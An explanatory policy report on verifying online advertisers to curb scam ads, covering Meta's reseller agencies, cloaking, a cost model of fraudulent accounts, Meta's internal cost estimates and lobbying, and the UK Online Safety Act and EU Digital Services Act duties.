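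Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who led its business integrity work, suggests measuring how often each agency's clients break the rules and dropping agencies above a set threshold. This would give an agency a reason to vet its clients, which it is better placed to do than Meta. Meta introduced a weaker version of the same idea, lower commissions, in early 2025, but this does not appear to have changed many agencies' behaviour.

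### When the platform does not know the buyer

Meta runs the system that places these advertisements, whereas in the open-display market, the service that shows an advertisement may not know who bought it.

The duty to use "all reasonable endeavours" in such cases comes from draft measure K1, which applies to H1 and many of Ofcom's other measures. The service would have to take every reasonable step within its power, but not commercially unreasonable ones. A step can be reasonable even if it reduces the service's revenue.

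Suppose a social network sells some of its ad space through outside companies, and the fictional Harrow Vale Bond Services buys it. The network has a contract with a supply-side platform, which collects bids, and could require it to accept only advertisers verified as acting for the business shown in the ad. The supply-side platform would need the same commitment from the demand-side platform where Harrow Vale registered, since only that company can ask Harrow Vale for evidence. Ofcom suggests performance targets and regular audits to check that each company does its part.

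The network would also keep a record, for at least three years, of which measures it could not apply, why, and what it did instead. Under the "safe harbour" in Ofcom's codes, a service that follows the codes counts as meeting its legal duty. Without K1, a service could qualify for this protection while doing nothing about advertisements from outside buyers, which would give fraudsters a reason to move to that service.

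K1's main weakness is that it places the duty on the service, while the evidence about the advertiser is held by a party two contracts removed from it. A large service can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a smaller one has less influence. Better information would help both. The industry standard buyers.json lets companies that sell advertising space see who is buying it, although it can only be as accurate as the information intermediaries supply.

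K1 would probably not apply to Meta's Chinese agencies. Ofcom expects a platform that runs its own advertising system to carry out the full checks. It assumes the platform has "full transparency" over who acts for an advertiser, but the Chinese case contradicts this. Ofcom's vouching check would not help either, because having one genuine client does not show who is renting an agency's other accounts. Verifying each client before it can use an agency's account would close this gap but create more work for honest agencies.

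### Pages that change after approval

A fraudster can link an advertisement to a harmless page and replace the page after approval. Cloaking makes the swap unnecessary by showing the harmless page to reviewers and the fraudulent one to other visitors. Both tricks undermine checks that depend on the page's content, such as working out which business an account represents or whether it sells financial products, but they do not defeat an identity check.

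Ofcom lists cloaked pages among the warning signs of a fraudulent advertisement. Propellerfish found that Chinese technology firms sell tools that make fraudulent advertisements look innocuous. A market for such tools suggests that many fraudsters use them. There is no reliable figure for how many scam advertisements involve cloaking, and a platform's own count would leave out every case in which the cloaking worked.

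Platforms can rescan landing pages after approval, at irregular times and from connections that look like ordinary users'. This should catch most cases where a fraudster has replaced the approved page. It is less reliable against cloaking, because the fraudster can show the harmless page to any visitor who seems suspicious. Victims see the fraudulent page, so a cluster of user complaints should prompt another scan even if the page looked clean the first time.

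### Unpaid posts and messages

A fraudster who cannot buy advertising can still post for free or send messages. The proposals in Ofcom's *Consultation* cover paid advertisements but not users' own posts, which come under separate rules on illegal content. A banned advertiser could keep posting, because Ofcom's proposed ban would only stop them from advertising to people in the UK.

Fraudsters already use these channels heavily. A 2020 European Commission survey, cited by Ofcom, attributed only 11% of scam and fraud experiences to online advertisements. In 2022 Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers and sent millions of messages a week. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Enforcement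 may have improved since then.

None of this shows that advertiser checks cause fraudsters to switch to unpaid posts. Those who switch also lose the targeting tools that find likely victims. Verification would therefore probably reduce harm even if some fraudsters did switch, but by less than the fall in scam advertisements would suggest.

### When an account is worth buying

No check stops every fraudster, but a platform can try to make fraud unprofitable. Suppose an account that passes the checks costs a fraudster k, and the fraudster spends S on advertisements before the platform bans the account. Let m be the net return on each dollar of advertising, after paying for the advertisement itself. If victims lose $1.50 for every dollar spent on advertisements, m is 0.5. The fraudster gains if:

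m × S > k

Dividing both sides by m gives the break-even point, k / m. With m = 0.5 and k = $80, the fraudster has to spend more than $160 before the ban to make a profit. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Account | Spending before ban (S) | Net return (m × S) | Cost of account (k) | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account capped at $100 | $100 | $50 | $80 | −$30 |
| Account banned after eight advertisements of $100 each | $800 | $400 | $80 | +$320 |
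| Account with no effective cap | $2,000 | $1,000 | $80 | +$920 |
| New account capped at $100, after AI makes accounts cheaper | $100 | $50 | $10 | +$40 |

The same identity check deters the fraudster in the first row but not those in the next two, so verification depends on spending limits and fast bans. An account's total spending before a ban is its daily spending multiplied by the number of days it survives, so a lower spending limit gives the platform more time to act. The platform has about 19 hours to ban an account spending $200 a day before the fraudster breaks even, compared with eight days for one spending $20 a day.

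Ofcom's draft measure H5 would shorten that time by requiring a ban after a single fraudulent advertisement. Many platforms now use warnings and strikes, so a fraudster can keep buying advertisements between them. A mistaken immediate ban would do more harm to an honest advertiser than a warning, so Ofcom would allow appeals if the platform misjudged the advertisement, banned the wrong person or overlooked an account takeover.

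Reliable measurements of account prices are scarce. The $30 that Reuters paid was for a journalist's test purchase and is not a market average, but at that price a fraudster with m = 0.5 would break even after spending $60 on advertisements. The 800 accounts that Meta's staff examined ran an average of $35,000 each in violating advertisements in a month. At the same m, an account would have to cost more than $17,500 to make that much spending unprofitable, and an identity check is very unlikely to cost a fraudster that much. A few very large accounts may have raised the average, and some of the advertisements were for banned goods rather than scams, but neither would close so large a gap.

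The model is most sensitive to m, which nobody outside the fraud can easily measure. Investment scams may earn far more than 50 cents per dollar, since one victim can lose thousands. If m were 5, an account capped at $100 would earn $420 after its $80 cost. The cap would have to be below $16 to deter the fraudster. For such scams, reviewing a risky account's advertisements before they run would work better than relying on a cap.

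If a fraudster takes over an account and the honest owner pays for the advertisements, the fraudster keeps the full $1.50 from each dollar spent. A hijacked account that costs $80 is then profitable even with a $100 spending limit. Established accounts are also likely to have higher limits, so a platform should lower an account's limit when that account suddenly changes what it advertises.

### Whether AI makes accounts too cheap to control

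AI can reduce k by making each attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. If an attempt costs $8 and one in ten succeeds, a working account costs $80 on average. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $2 and doubles the success rate to one in five, the average falls to $10. The $100 cap that used to deter the fraudster now leaves a profit of $40, as in the last row of the table.

A small profit per account matters more when software opens the accounts. A person might not bother to open one for $40, but a program that opened 1,000 would make $40,000. The platform would have to reduce the cap to less than $20 to make fraudsters lose money on each account again, which would also hurt honest new businesses.

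AI makes it cheaper to forge a passport, but it does less to reduce the cost of getting a new payment card, an account with years of honest history, or access to a real bank's email. Platforms can raise the cost of an account, k, by requiring these kinds of evidence and by refusing cards and devices seen on banned accounts.

Some evidence suggests that platforms' choices mattered more than AI in 2024 and 2025. Propellerfish found that would-be abusers in China considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent, while TikTok was stricter and Google required thorough identity checks. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their methods and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Fraudsters could use the same AI tools against all three companies. If an agency will rent out an account for $30, using AI to pass the checks instead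 saves a fraudster at most $30, so the agency is the more urgent problem.

That evidence is more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Without regular data on what accounts cost, no one can tell whether k is now rising or falling. A platform can collect this data by paying testers to buy accounts and try forged documents on its own checks. If the price falls, the platform can immediately lower the spending limit for new accounts while it works on a better test for forgeries.

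## What verification costs platforms and advertisers

Checks that make advertising accounts more expensive for fraudsters also cost platforms money and take up honest advertisers' time. Estimates of the cost to platforms range from tens of thousands of pounds a year to billions of dollars.

The highest figures come from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in a December 2025 investigation. Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce, and thought Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. The lowest figures come from Ofcom, which estimated what draft measure H1 would cost a single platform.

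| | Meta's internal estimates | Ofcom's estimate for H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers covered | All of Meta's, worldwide | 400,000 new accounts a year at one platform |
| Introducing the checks | About $2 billion | £109,000–313,000 |
| Running them each year | Not reported separately | £48,000–108,000 |
| One check | At least $20, from one vendor | 4p by email, 5p by text message |
| Lost revenue | Up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion | No figure, but Ofcom considers the risk very low |

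### Why the estimates are so far apart

Sending passcodes to 400,000 accounts would cost £16,000–20,000 a year at Ofcom's prices, while checking the same accounts at $20 each would cost $8 million. Part of the gap comes from the kind of check. The $20 price came from a company that verifies advertisers for Google, so it probably covers examining identity documents, which takes far more work than sending a code. According to one document, Meta's staff found the price too high. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that, regardless of cost, Meta did not use the vendor because the vendor's process took too long.

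Vendor fees are unlikely to account for all of the $2 billion, which would pay for 100 million checks at $20 each. The total may include staff and software, but Reuters did not publish a breakdown. According to the documents, Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks, which suggests it already had most of the technology.

Ofcom's estimate also has large gaps, and Ofcom acknowledges that its total is probably too low. The estimate leaves out checks on existing accounts. It also leaves out H1's risk checks and account restrictions, because these would vary too much between platforms. The 4p price covers only the passcode. Before sending one, the platform has to work out which business the account represents and find a mailbox that really belongs to it, and Ofcom does not estimate the cost of this work.

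A small share of difficult cases would add a lot to the total. If 5% of the 400,000 new accounts each needed ten minutes of a reviewer's time, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours, or 444 working days. Ofcom values a day of a content moderator's time at roughly £190–390, so the reviews would cost £84,000–173,000 a year and more than double Ofcom's estimate of running costs. The platform would still pay less than £300,000 a year in total, about what 250 victims lose at Ofcom's average of £1,137 each.

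### How much revenue is at stake

For Meta, the possible loss of revenue matters much more than the cost of the checks. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, so 4.8% would now be about $9.6 billion a year. Showing fewer advertisements saves a platform very little, so most of the lost revenue would come out of profit. In 2024, $7.9 billion was about 11% of Meta's operating profit.

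Some of this money comes from fraudsters, however, and verification is meant to cut it off. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods, so in principle the whole 4.8% could come from advertisers it should not serve. It could also come largely from honest firms that would give up on the paperwork. Reuters did not report how much of the estimate comes from each group.

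The loss also depends on how much the next advertiser pays for the space. If a fraudster would have paid $10 for a slot and the next advertiser pays $9, removing the fraudster costs the platform $1. An estimate that counts the full $10 is ten times too high. It is unclear which method Meta's staff used, though "up to" suggests that 4.8% was their upper limit.

Even that upper limit implies that most advertisers would stay. About 45% of Meta's advertising revenue came from unverified advertisers in 2024. If the staff used that share, a loss of 4.8% of total revenue means Meta expected to keep roughly nine-tenths of this group's spending.

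Google's experience also suggests that a large platform can afford universal verification. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. But its checks don't always establish whether an advertiser belongs to the business it names, as the fake Lyca Mobile advertisement showed, and stricter checks would cost more.

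### Who pays for a scam advertisement

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that victims lose $1.50 for every dollar a fraudster spends on advertisements. The platform receives $1 and the fraudster keeps 50 cents. If the platform blocks the advertisement, it loses up to $1 and the victims save $1.50, but the platform receives none of that saving. A platform that considers only its own income will therefore skip some checks that would save victims more than they cost.

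Making platforms liable for victims' losses would change this calculation. One internal analysis put Meta's possible liability in Europe and Britain at up to $9.3 billion.

Meta says in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) that it already has good reasons to fight fraud, and describes expanding verification in high-risk areas such as investment advertising. Stone said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on Meta's platforms. Meta's argument is plausible, since people who lose money may stop trusting advertisements, and honest firms have to bid against fraudsters. But a loss of trust may take years to reduce revenue, while blocking a large advertiser reduces it immediately.

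According to Reuters reporting republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertising, while it earned about $7 billion a year from the advertisements with the clearest signs of fraud. The fines would therefore equal at most about seven weeks of that revenue. According to an internal Meta document from November 2024, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

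The same concern about revenue affected how quickly Meta planned to act. In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg with a "moderate" approach that would focus on countries where Meta feared regulation soon. They then set targets for reducing the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. Meta put that share at 10.1% for 2024 and aimed for 7.3% at the end of 2025, 6% at the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone has called the 10.1% estimate too broad. If it was roughly right, Meta would still earn more than $11 billion a year from such advertising after meeting every target, based on its 2025 revenue.

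Meta allowed its vetting team to cost the company up to 0.15% of revenue. A 4.8% loss is 32 times that amount, so the team could not have adopted universal verification on its own. Stone denied that 0.15% was a hard limit, but the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

The possible penalties have since grown. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) named advertiser verification as one way Meta could reduce the risk of scam ads. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. That is more than the highest estimate of Meta's annual loss from universal verification, although the actual fine could be much smaller. Meta rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop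 Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

### How Meta dealt with regulators

In internal documents, Meta described its position on universal verification as "reactive only", meaning it would lobby against verification rules and introduce the checks only where lawmakers required them. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation and said it was not company policy to act only when forced.

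The documents reported by Carrier Management include Meta's step-by-step plan for delaying verification rules. A year before it expected a new rule, Meta would offer a voluntary verification process and ask the regulator for time to see whether it worked. Six months later it would require checks for "new and risky" advertisers. If the regulator still insisted on universal verification, staff were to "keep engaging" about an extension. Meta also changed its ad library in ways that made scams harder for regulators to find.

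Some of this is ordinary lobbying, and a company can reasonably argue for checking only risky advertisers. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". But Meta's staff had written in November 2024 that know-your-customer policies were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". Both statements can be true, because verification can be effective even if other measures are more so. Meta could support its argument by publishing how much fraud each measure prevents and what it costs.

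Meta planned to verify every advertiser without being required to. Staff wrote in November 2024 that announcing this goal would help in negotiations with lawmakers and let Meta "set our own definitions of verification". They intended to announce it in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement to the second half, and then cancelled it because Meta's leadership had changed its mind, according to an internal document that gave no reason for the change. Reuters reported no explanation from Stone beyond his general denial that Meta stalls regulators.

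Meta helped Hong Kong regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter" while the regulators were considering stricter rules. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that "skillful negotiations" had removed language that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. The lobbyist wrote that the final text "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

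Meta's only reported response to the Hong Kong account was again Stone's general denial. Google, which also signed the charter, said it joined voluntarily because it thought the charter would benefit customers. Hong Kong's financial regulators said they had no power to impose verification themselves, so it is less certain that the lobbying prevented a binding rule. But the lobbyist's description suggests the charter required almost nothing new of Meta.

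### How much of Meta's revenue comes from verified advertisers

Despite this resistance, Meta has verified more of its advertisers. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by December 2025, according to Stone. In March 2026, Meta set a target of 90% by the end of the year.

The most recent public figure is a share of advertisers rather than revenue. In November 2026, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of "our advertisers" were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). It is unclear whether she meant advertisers in Türkiye or worldwide. Large advertisers are more likely to be verified, so the verified half could easily account for well over 70% of revenue. Google's figure of more than 90% is also a share of advertisers, so it represents much wider coverage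 than Meta's target would.

Even if Meta meets its target, 10% of revenue will still come from unverified advertisers. At 2025 levels, that would be about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion Meta once projected from scams and banned goods. Most of it may come from honest small businesses, but the exemption is large enough to matter if Meta misjudges which advertisers are low-risk.

The increase from 55% to 70% does not seem to have hurt Meta much, as its total revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Revenue might have grown slightly faster without the extra checks, but any loss was small compared with the company's growth. The most reluctant advertisers may be among those still unverified.

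### What small businesses have to prove

A business that advertises every week will usually complete a verification check. The cost is proportionally higher for someone who wants to spend $50 once. A $20 check adds 40% to the cost of that campaign but only 0.02% to the cost of a $100,000 one, whether the platform or the advertiser pays. This is the best argument for exempting small advertisers, and a spending limit on unverified accounts would reduce the risk of doing so.

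Small firms may also lack the right evidence. A dog groomer who works alone might have a free email address, a personal bank card and a social media page, but no company registration, corporate card or web domain. Sending a code to the phone number on her own page would prove little. Under H1 the platform could check her legal name instead, probably with a passport or driving licence. Advertisers with few business documents may therefore have to hand over more personal ones.

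Ofcom acknowledges that some small businesses will fail verification because they lack a corporate email address, do not appear on a company register or submit outdated information. Its proposed right of appeal is meant to correct these mistakes. An appeal may succeed too late to help a seasonal business, such as a Christmas tree seller whose account the platform rejects in December.

Ofcom thinks the checks are unlikely to drive many advertisers away, because the largest platforms reach so many people. It also expects platforms to make the checks as quick and easy as they can. But a small firm may want that reach and still lack a document it needs to pass. The incentive to make checks easy can also lead a platform to make them weak.

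The most useful evidence would be how many honest advertisers start the checks but never finish, and how many refused advertisers later win an appeal. Neither Ofcom nor Reuters gives these numbers. Platforms could publish both, but a low number of successful appeals would be hard to interpret because some honest advertisers give up without appealing.

As a rough illustration, suppose a check takes each of Ofcom's 400,000 new advertisers 15 minutes, and their time is worth £20 an hour. That costs them £2 million a year. If the platform also wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each refused advertiser loses £500 in profit, the total rises to £6 million, more than 50 times Ofcom's highest estimate of the platform's running costs.

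If ten platforms of this size ran such checks, advertisers would lose about £60 million a year. The checks would offset that loss if they prevented about 8% of the £726–809 million in annual harm that Ofcom attributes to fraudulent advertising. The assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that a quick, accurate check is worth much more than one that saves the platform a few pence.

These controls favor established businesses, which already have the documents and account history that a platform wants, while a new competitor may face a spending limit in its first weeks. But an internal Meta analysis from 2022 classed seven in ten new advertisers as promoters of "low quality" products, illicit goods or scams. According to Stone, Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. Low-quality products are not necessarily fraudulent, but the figure is high enough to justify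 checking new advertisers more closely than established ones.

Meta also sells some businesses a form of verification. Its "Verified for Business" subscription costs up to $349.99 a month and includes a badge, customer support and protection against impersonation. A badge is worth less when every advertiser has passed a similar check, and managers feared that subscriptions would fall if Meta verified everyone. This gives the company another reason not to do so.

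### Identity records and anonymous advertisers

Verification creates records that someone could steal or misuse. Ofcom expects H1 to involve large-scale processing of personal data, possibly including especially sensitive data. UK data protection law requires platforms to collect only the data they need, and it restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. A platform that automatically refuses a business may therefore have to offer human review.

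To keep banned advertisers from coming back, a platform has to remember who they are, which can conflict with privacy. It can reduce the privacy risk by deleting identity documents after checking them and storing card or phone numbers only as scrambled codes made with a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so the platform can still recognise it. But if email addresses are stored this way, even a small change produces a completely different code, which makes it harder to detect fraudsters who slightly alter an old address.

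Some honest advertisers have reason to hide their names. An exiled opposition group might pay to reach people in its home country, and a women's refuge might want to advertise without revealing who works there. A platform can verify these advertisers without showing their names to users. But regulators often want some identity details to be public, so that users can see who paid for an advertisement. Rules that require this would need an exception for people who could be endangered by it.

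Private verification does not fully protect a dissident, because a government could demand the records or a hacker could steal them. H1 reduces this risk by not requiring identity documents. Anonymous users could still publish unpaid posts, although they could no longer pay for a larger audience.

Ofcom acknowledges that the checks could restrict freedom of expression. Platforms might adopt stricter policies than they need to, to be sure of complying, and so keep out lawful advertisers. Users would then miss information they had a right to receive. Ofcom provisionally considers this restriction proportionate because fraudulent advertising does so much harm. Its argument is stronger for a short delay than for a permanent refusal, so it depends on fast and fair appeals.

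### How far the comparison with banks holds

Supporters of verification often say that advertising platforms should check who their customers are, as banks do. The nonprofit Check My Ads called for this in September 2026 (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). It pointed out that platforms have no common standard, so a fraudster can move from one to another. The UK's National Economic Crime Centre has also told Ofcom that checks in banking work well and that advertising needs a similar system.

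Banks show that an industry can check a very large number of customers and examine the riskier ones more closely. Banks are weaker evidence that these checks prevent fraud. Scam victims regularly send money to bank accounts that criminals control, and neither Ofcom nor Check My Ads gives a figure for how much crime bank checks stop or what they cost.

Identity records can still help investigators, but only if the authorities where the fraudster operates will act. After fraudsters used the Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account to steal from her colleagues, an Edmonton police investigator helped trace C$65,000 to bank accounts in Nigeria. He told Reuters that the police could not touch the money. A platform that knows the name of a fraudster abroad may face the same problem, but it can at least stop that person from advertising.

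A bank can spread the cost of a check over the years it may keep a customer, while an advertiser may run one small campaign and leave. But strict checks are easier to justify for advertisers, because losing access to advertising usually does less damage than losing a bank account, which can prevent someone from receiving wages or paying rent. The exception is businesses that get most of their customers through advertising.

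One clear advantage platforms have over banks is that they can see what the advertiser tells the victim. If an ad promises guaranteed returns and a victim then sends £5,000 to an unfamiliar account, the bank sees the payment but not the promise. The platform sees the promise and can use it to decide which advertisers need a closer look.

The phone industry is a closer comparison for advertising agencies than banking is. Phone companies sometimes pass numbers on to other companies, which supply them to customers. Ofcom's guidance is that phone companies should check who is receiving the numbers, because scammers may end up using them. Meta's Chinese resellers pass on advertising accounts in much the same way, and a similar rule would require Meta to check each agency before giving it accounts to share.

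## What the law requires in the UK, the EU and the United States

According to its internal documents, Meta intended to verify every advertiser only where the law required it. The law can put pressure on a platform by requiring it to run adequate systems against scam advertising, requiring it to verify advertisers, or making it pay for victims' losses. These approaches differ in what someone has to prove before the platform pays anything.

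### The UK duty to run proportionate systems

Section 38 of the Online Safety Act 2023 covers the largest social media services, and section 39 covers the largest search services. As Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) explains, each service must use proportionate systems and processes designed to:

- prevent people from encountering fraudulent advertisements
- minimise how long those advertisements stay available
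- remove them swiftly once the platform becomes aware of them

The duty applies to how the platform works, not to each advertisement, so a platform that shows a deepfake of a banker has not necessarily broken the law, even if someone loses money. To establish a breach, Ofcom would have to show that the platform's systems were inadequate.

For search services, the duty extends to the page that opens when a user clicks an advertisement, but not to anything the user visits after that. It would therefore cover the first page of the copycat Lyca Mobile site, but not another site that page linked to.

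Section 40 lists the offences that make a paid advertisement fraudulent. They include promoting investments without permission, fraud by false representation, falsely claiming to be authorised, and making misleading statements about investments. A platform can treat an advertisement as fraudulent without a conviction if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the advertiser's state of mind, and that no defence would succeed.

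Identifying an ordinary fraud requires inferring that the advertiser is dishonest. Unlawful financial promotion does not require dishonesty, so a licence check can often show whether an advertiser has committed that offence.

The Act sets no target for how many scams a platform must stop. The nature and severity of the possible harm, and how much control the platform has over the placement of advertisements, are particularly relevant to what is proportionate. Meta and Google run their own auctions, so they would find it hard to argue that they lack control. A discussion forum that sells its advertising space through several outside firms would have a better case.

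Ofcom's code of practice will turn these general duties into specific measures. The code offers a safe harbour to platforms that follow it, but platforms may use other measures instead. Ignoring the code does not in itself expose a platform to legal proceedings, although Ofcom and the courts must take the relevant parts into account. For many other duties, the Act lists what Ofcom must consider when a platform chooses its own approach, but Ofcom believes this list does not apply to fraudulent advertising. Platforms therefore have little guidance on which alternatives would be enough, and most will probably follow the code because it is safer.

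That protection also makes the wording of the code very important, because a platform that follows a measure has complied even if the measure turns out to be weak and many scams get through.

A platform that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, Anadolu Agency reported. In serious cases Ofcom can also apply to disrupt a service's operation in the UK, according to KBY Technologies' *Scam Adverts on Social Media*, which summarises a government statement, but neither penalty compensates victims.

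### Which services the duty covers

The duties apply to the 15 services that Ofcom listed in its *Register of categorised services* in July 2026. Eleven are in Category 1, which covers the largest services where users share content: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. The other four are search services in Category 2A: Google Search, Bing, the search function of ChatGPT, and Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant on Facebook.

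A service enters Category 1 if it has a recommendation system and 34 million UK users, or 7 million if users can also share or forward content. The threshold for search services is 7 million. According to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), a few assessments are still open, and services may join or leave the register as their audiences change.

ChatGPT's entry covers the search engine but not necessarily the rest of the chatbot. So if a chatbot shows a paid advertisement beside an answer, the platform and Ofcom may have to decide whether that answer was a search result. This distinction will matter more as people replace more of their searches with questions to chatbots.

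The advertising duties do not cover many of the places where people encounter scams. eBay, Gumtree, Vinted, Discord and Nextdoor are in Category 2B, which is not subject to these duties. Meta's Threads and Messenger are on a separate list of services that may join Category 1 later. News websites that show advertisements from the open-display market are not on the register either.

Some of these gaps may matter less than they appear to, because an advertiser can use one Meta account to reach people on several Meta services. A check on that account would protect users of Threads as well as Facebook. But Meta could in principle let an unverified account advertise only on services outside the register. A duty that applied to Meta's advertising system, rather than to each service, would prevent this.

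### What the draft code adds to account checks

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) proposes nearly 40 measures and describes them as layers, because Ofcom thinks no single measure would be enough. It emphasises account controls most, with checks, licence rules, account security and bans in H1 to H5. The other layers are meant to find the advertisements that get past those checks.

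| Layer | What a platform would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify which features of an account or advertisement signal fraud, and update the list at least once a year |
| Governance | Name someone accountable to its most senior body, train staff, and have an independent function check that its measures work |
| Advertising tools | Test AI tools that generate advertisements |
| Moderation | Review suspected scams, remove them swiftly, and set targets for doing so |
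| Complaints | Investigate reports and give expert organisations a dedicated channel |
| Ad library | Publish every advertisement that UK users could see |

Under the complaints measures, a platform would have to treat a complaint about an advertisement as a reason to suspect fraud, and review the advertisement, unless the complaint was manifestly unfounded. It could dismiss unfounded complaints only under a written policy. This would be a large change for a company like Meta, whose staff found that the company mishandled nearly all valid reports about fraudulent messages, although the new rule would cover only reports about advertisements.

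The ad library would let outsiders check how well the other layers work. Platforms would have to keep each advertisement in the library for a year after it last ran and update the library at least daily. Users could search by keyword, exact phrase or advertiser, and researchers could download data automatically. Entries would also show the account's previous names, which would help expose accounts that ran harmless advertisements under one name and scams under another. Meta's tactic of deleting scams that regulators might find in its library would be riskier if deleted advertisements had to remain on record.

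The draft code's main weakness is that much of it regulates procedure. A platform would set its own performance targets for moderation, write its own account policy and choose its own fraud indicators. Ofcom could challenge a target that was obviously too low, but the draft does not limit the share of advertisements that may be fraudulent. The advantage is flexibility, since a fixed rule about one type of scam would soon be out of date.

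Ofcom's *Overview* says that no major platform has all of the proposed measures in place. The code would therefore require changes from all of them.

### When the UK duties begin

The consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027. Before the duties start, Ofcom must send the code to the Secretary of State, who can demand changes only for exceptional reasons, such as national security or public safety. The code then goes before Parliament for 40 days. If neither House rejects it, Ofcom issues the code. It comes into force 21 days later, and sections 38 and 39 bind platforms from that day.

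If the government put the code before Parliament on 30 June 2027, the duties could begin on about 30 August at the earliest. Autumn is more likely, because long parliamentary recesses do not count towards the 40 days. By then, platforms will have had no duty under the Act to prevent fraudulent advertising for the four years since it became law.

The code still lacks an important part on "proactive technology", software that looks for scam advertisements without waiting for someone to report them. Ofcom planned to consult on this in the autumn but, as of early December, does not appear to have published the consultation.

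Ofcom wanted to settle its rules on such software for ordinary user posts first. The minister for online safety, Ian Murray, put those rules before Parliament on 16 November. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) said that Ofcom planned to consult in spring 2027 on using the software against "a wider range of harms", but he did not mention advertising. The advertising consultation may be part of that one or may still appear separately.

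A delay would weaken the licence check in H2, which depends on detection to find undeclared financial advertisements. If Ofcom does not consult on detection until spring, it will have little time to include detection in a final code by mid-2027. It could finalise the account checks first and add detection later, but the licence check would then remain weaker for longer.

The Act also requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and unbiased a technology is before recommending it, and bars Ofcom from recommending software that analyses users' private messages. WhatsApp is on the register, so Ofcom could recommend scanning the advertisements shown there, but not the chats in which many investment scams continue.

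### How banks and consumer groups responded

The consumer group Which? called the proposals "a significant step" towards holding technology firms accountable, but criticised the timetable, which leaves people unprotected until 2027 at the earliest. MoneySavingExpert (2026), a consumer finance site, had complained in May that repeated delays had left the public facing unpoliced social media scams for about a decade.

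Advertisers also support regulation. Steve Chester of ISBA, which represents British advertisers, said proportionate regulation was "the right thing to do" and hoped platforms would adopt the measures wherever possible, according to Retail Gazette's *Ofcom makes it legal requirement for Big Tech to prevent scam ads* (2026). ISBA's members tend to be large brands, which suffer when fraudsters copy them and already have the documents that verification requires. Their support is therefore little evidence of how a self-employed dog groomer would cope with verification.

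Which? has asked for more verification than Ofcom proposes. In an earlier submission, *The Ofcom consultation on Call for evidence*, Which? said platforms "must" introduce effective know-your-customer checks when advertisers join. It argued that fraudsters move between types of advertising to avoid restrictions on any one of them, which is a good reason not to rely only on licence checks for financial products. Ofcom's proposed H1 would check every new account but would not require proof of identity.

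Banks have a direct interest in advertiser verification because, since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half, and a platform that sold the advertisement pays nothing. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says that two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms and that technology firms profit from them (Computer Weekly, *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*, 2026). That figure includes ordinary posts and messages, so the share that began with an advertisement must be smaller. The banks' basic complaint is still sound, because payment firms must cover the loss although the platform may have had the best chance to prevent it.

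### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also regulates platforms' systems. Articles 34 and 35 require services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, including the spread of illegal content, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The articles do not require any specific measure against scam advertising, so the European Commission has to show that the platform's measures were not enough.

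Enforcement takes a long time. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising, and issued its preliminary finding on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later, in December 2026. Meta can still contest that finding, and a final decision could then go to court. In September 2025 the Commission also asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they deal with financial scams. It uses such requests to gather evidence, and they do not mean a company has broken the law.

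Some of the DSA's other rules are more specific:

- Article 16 requires platforms to let people report illegal content.
- Article 23 requires them to suspend users who frequently post content that is manifestly illegal.
- Article 26 requires each advertisement to show on whose behalf it appears and, if different, who paid for it.
- Article 39 requires the largest services to keep an ad library.

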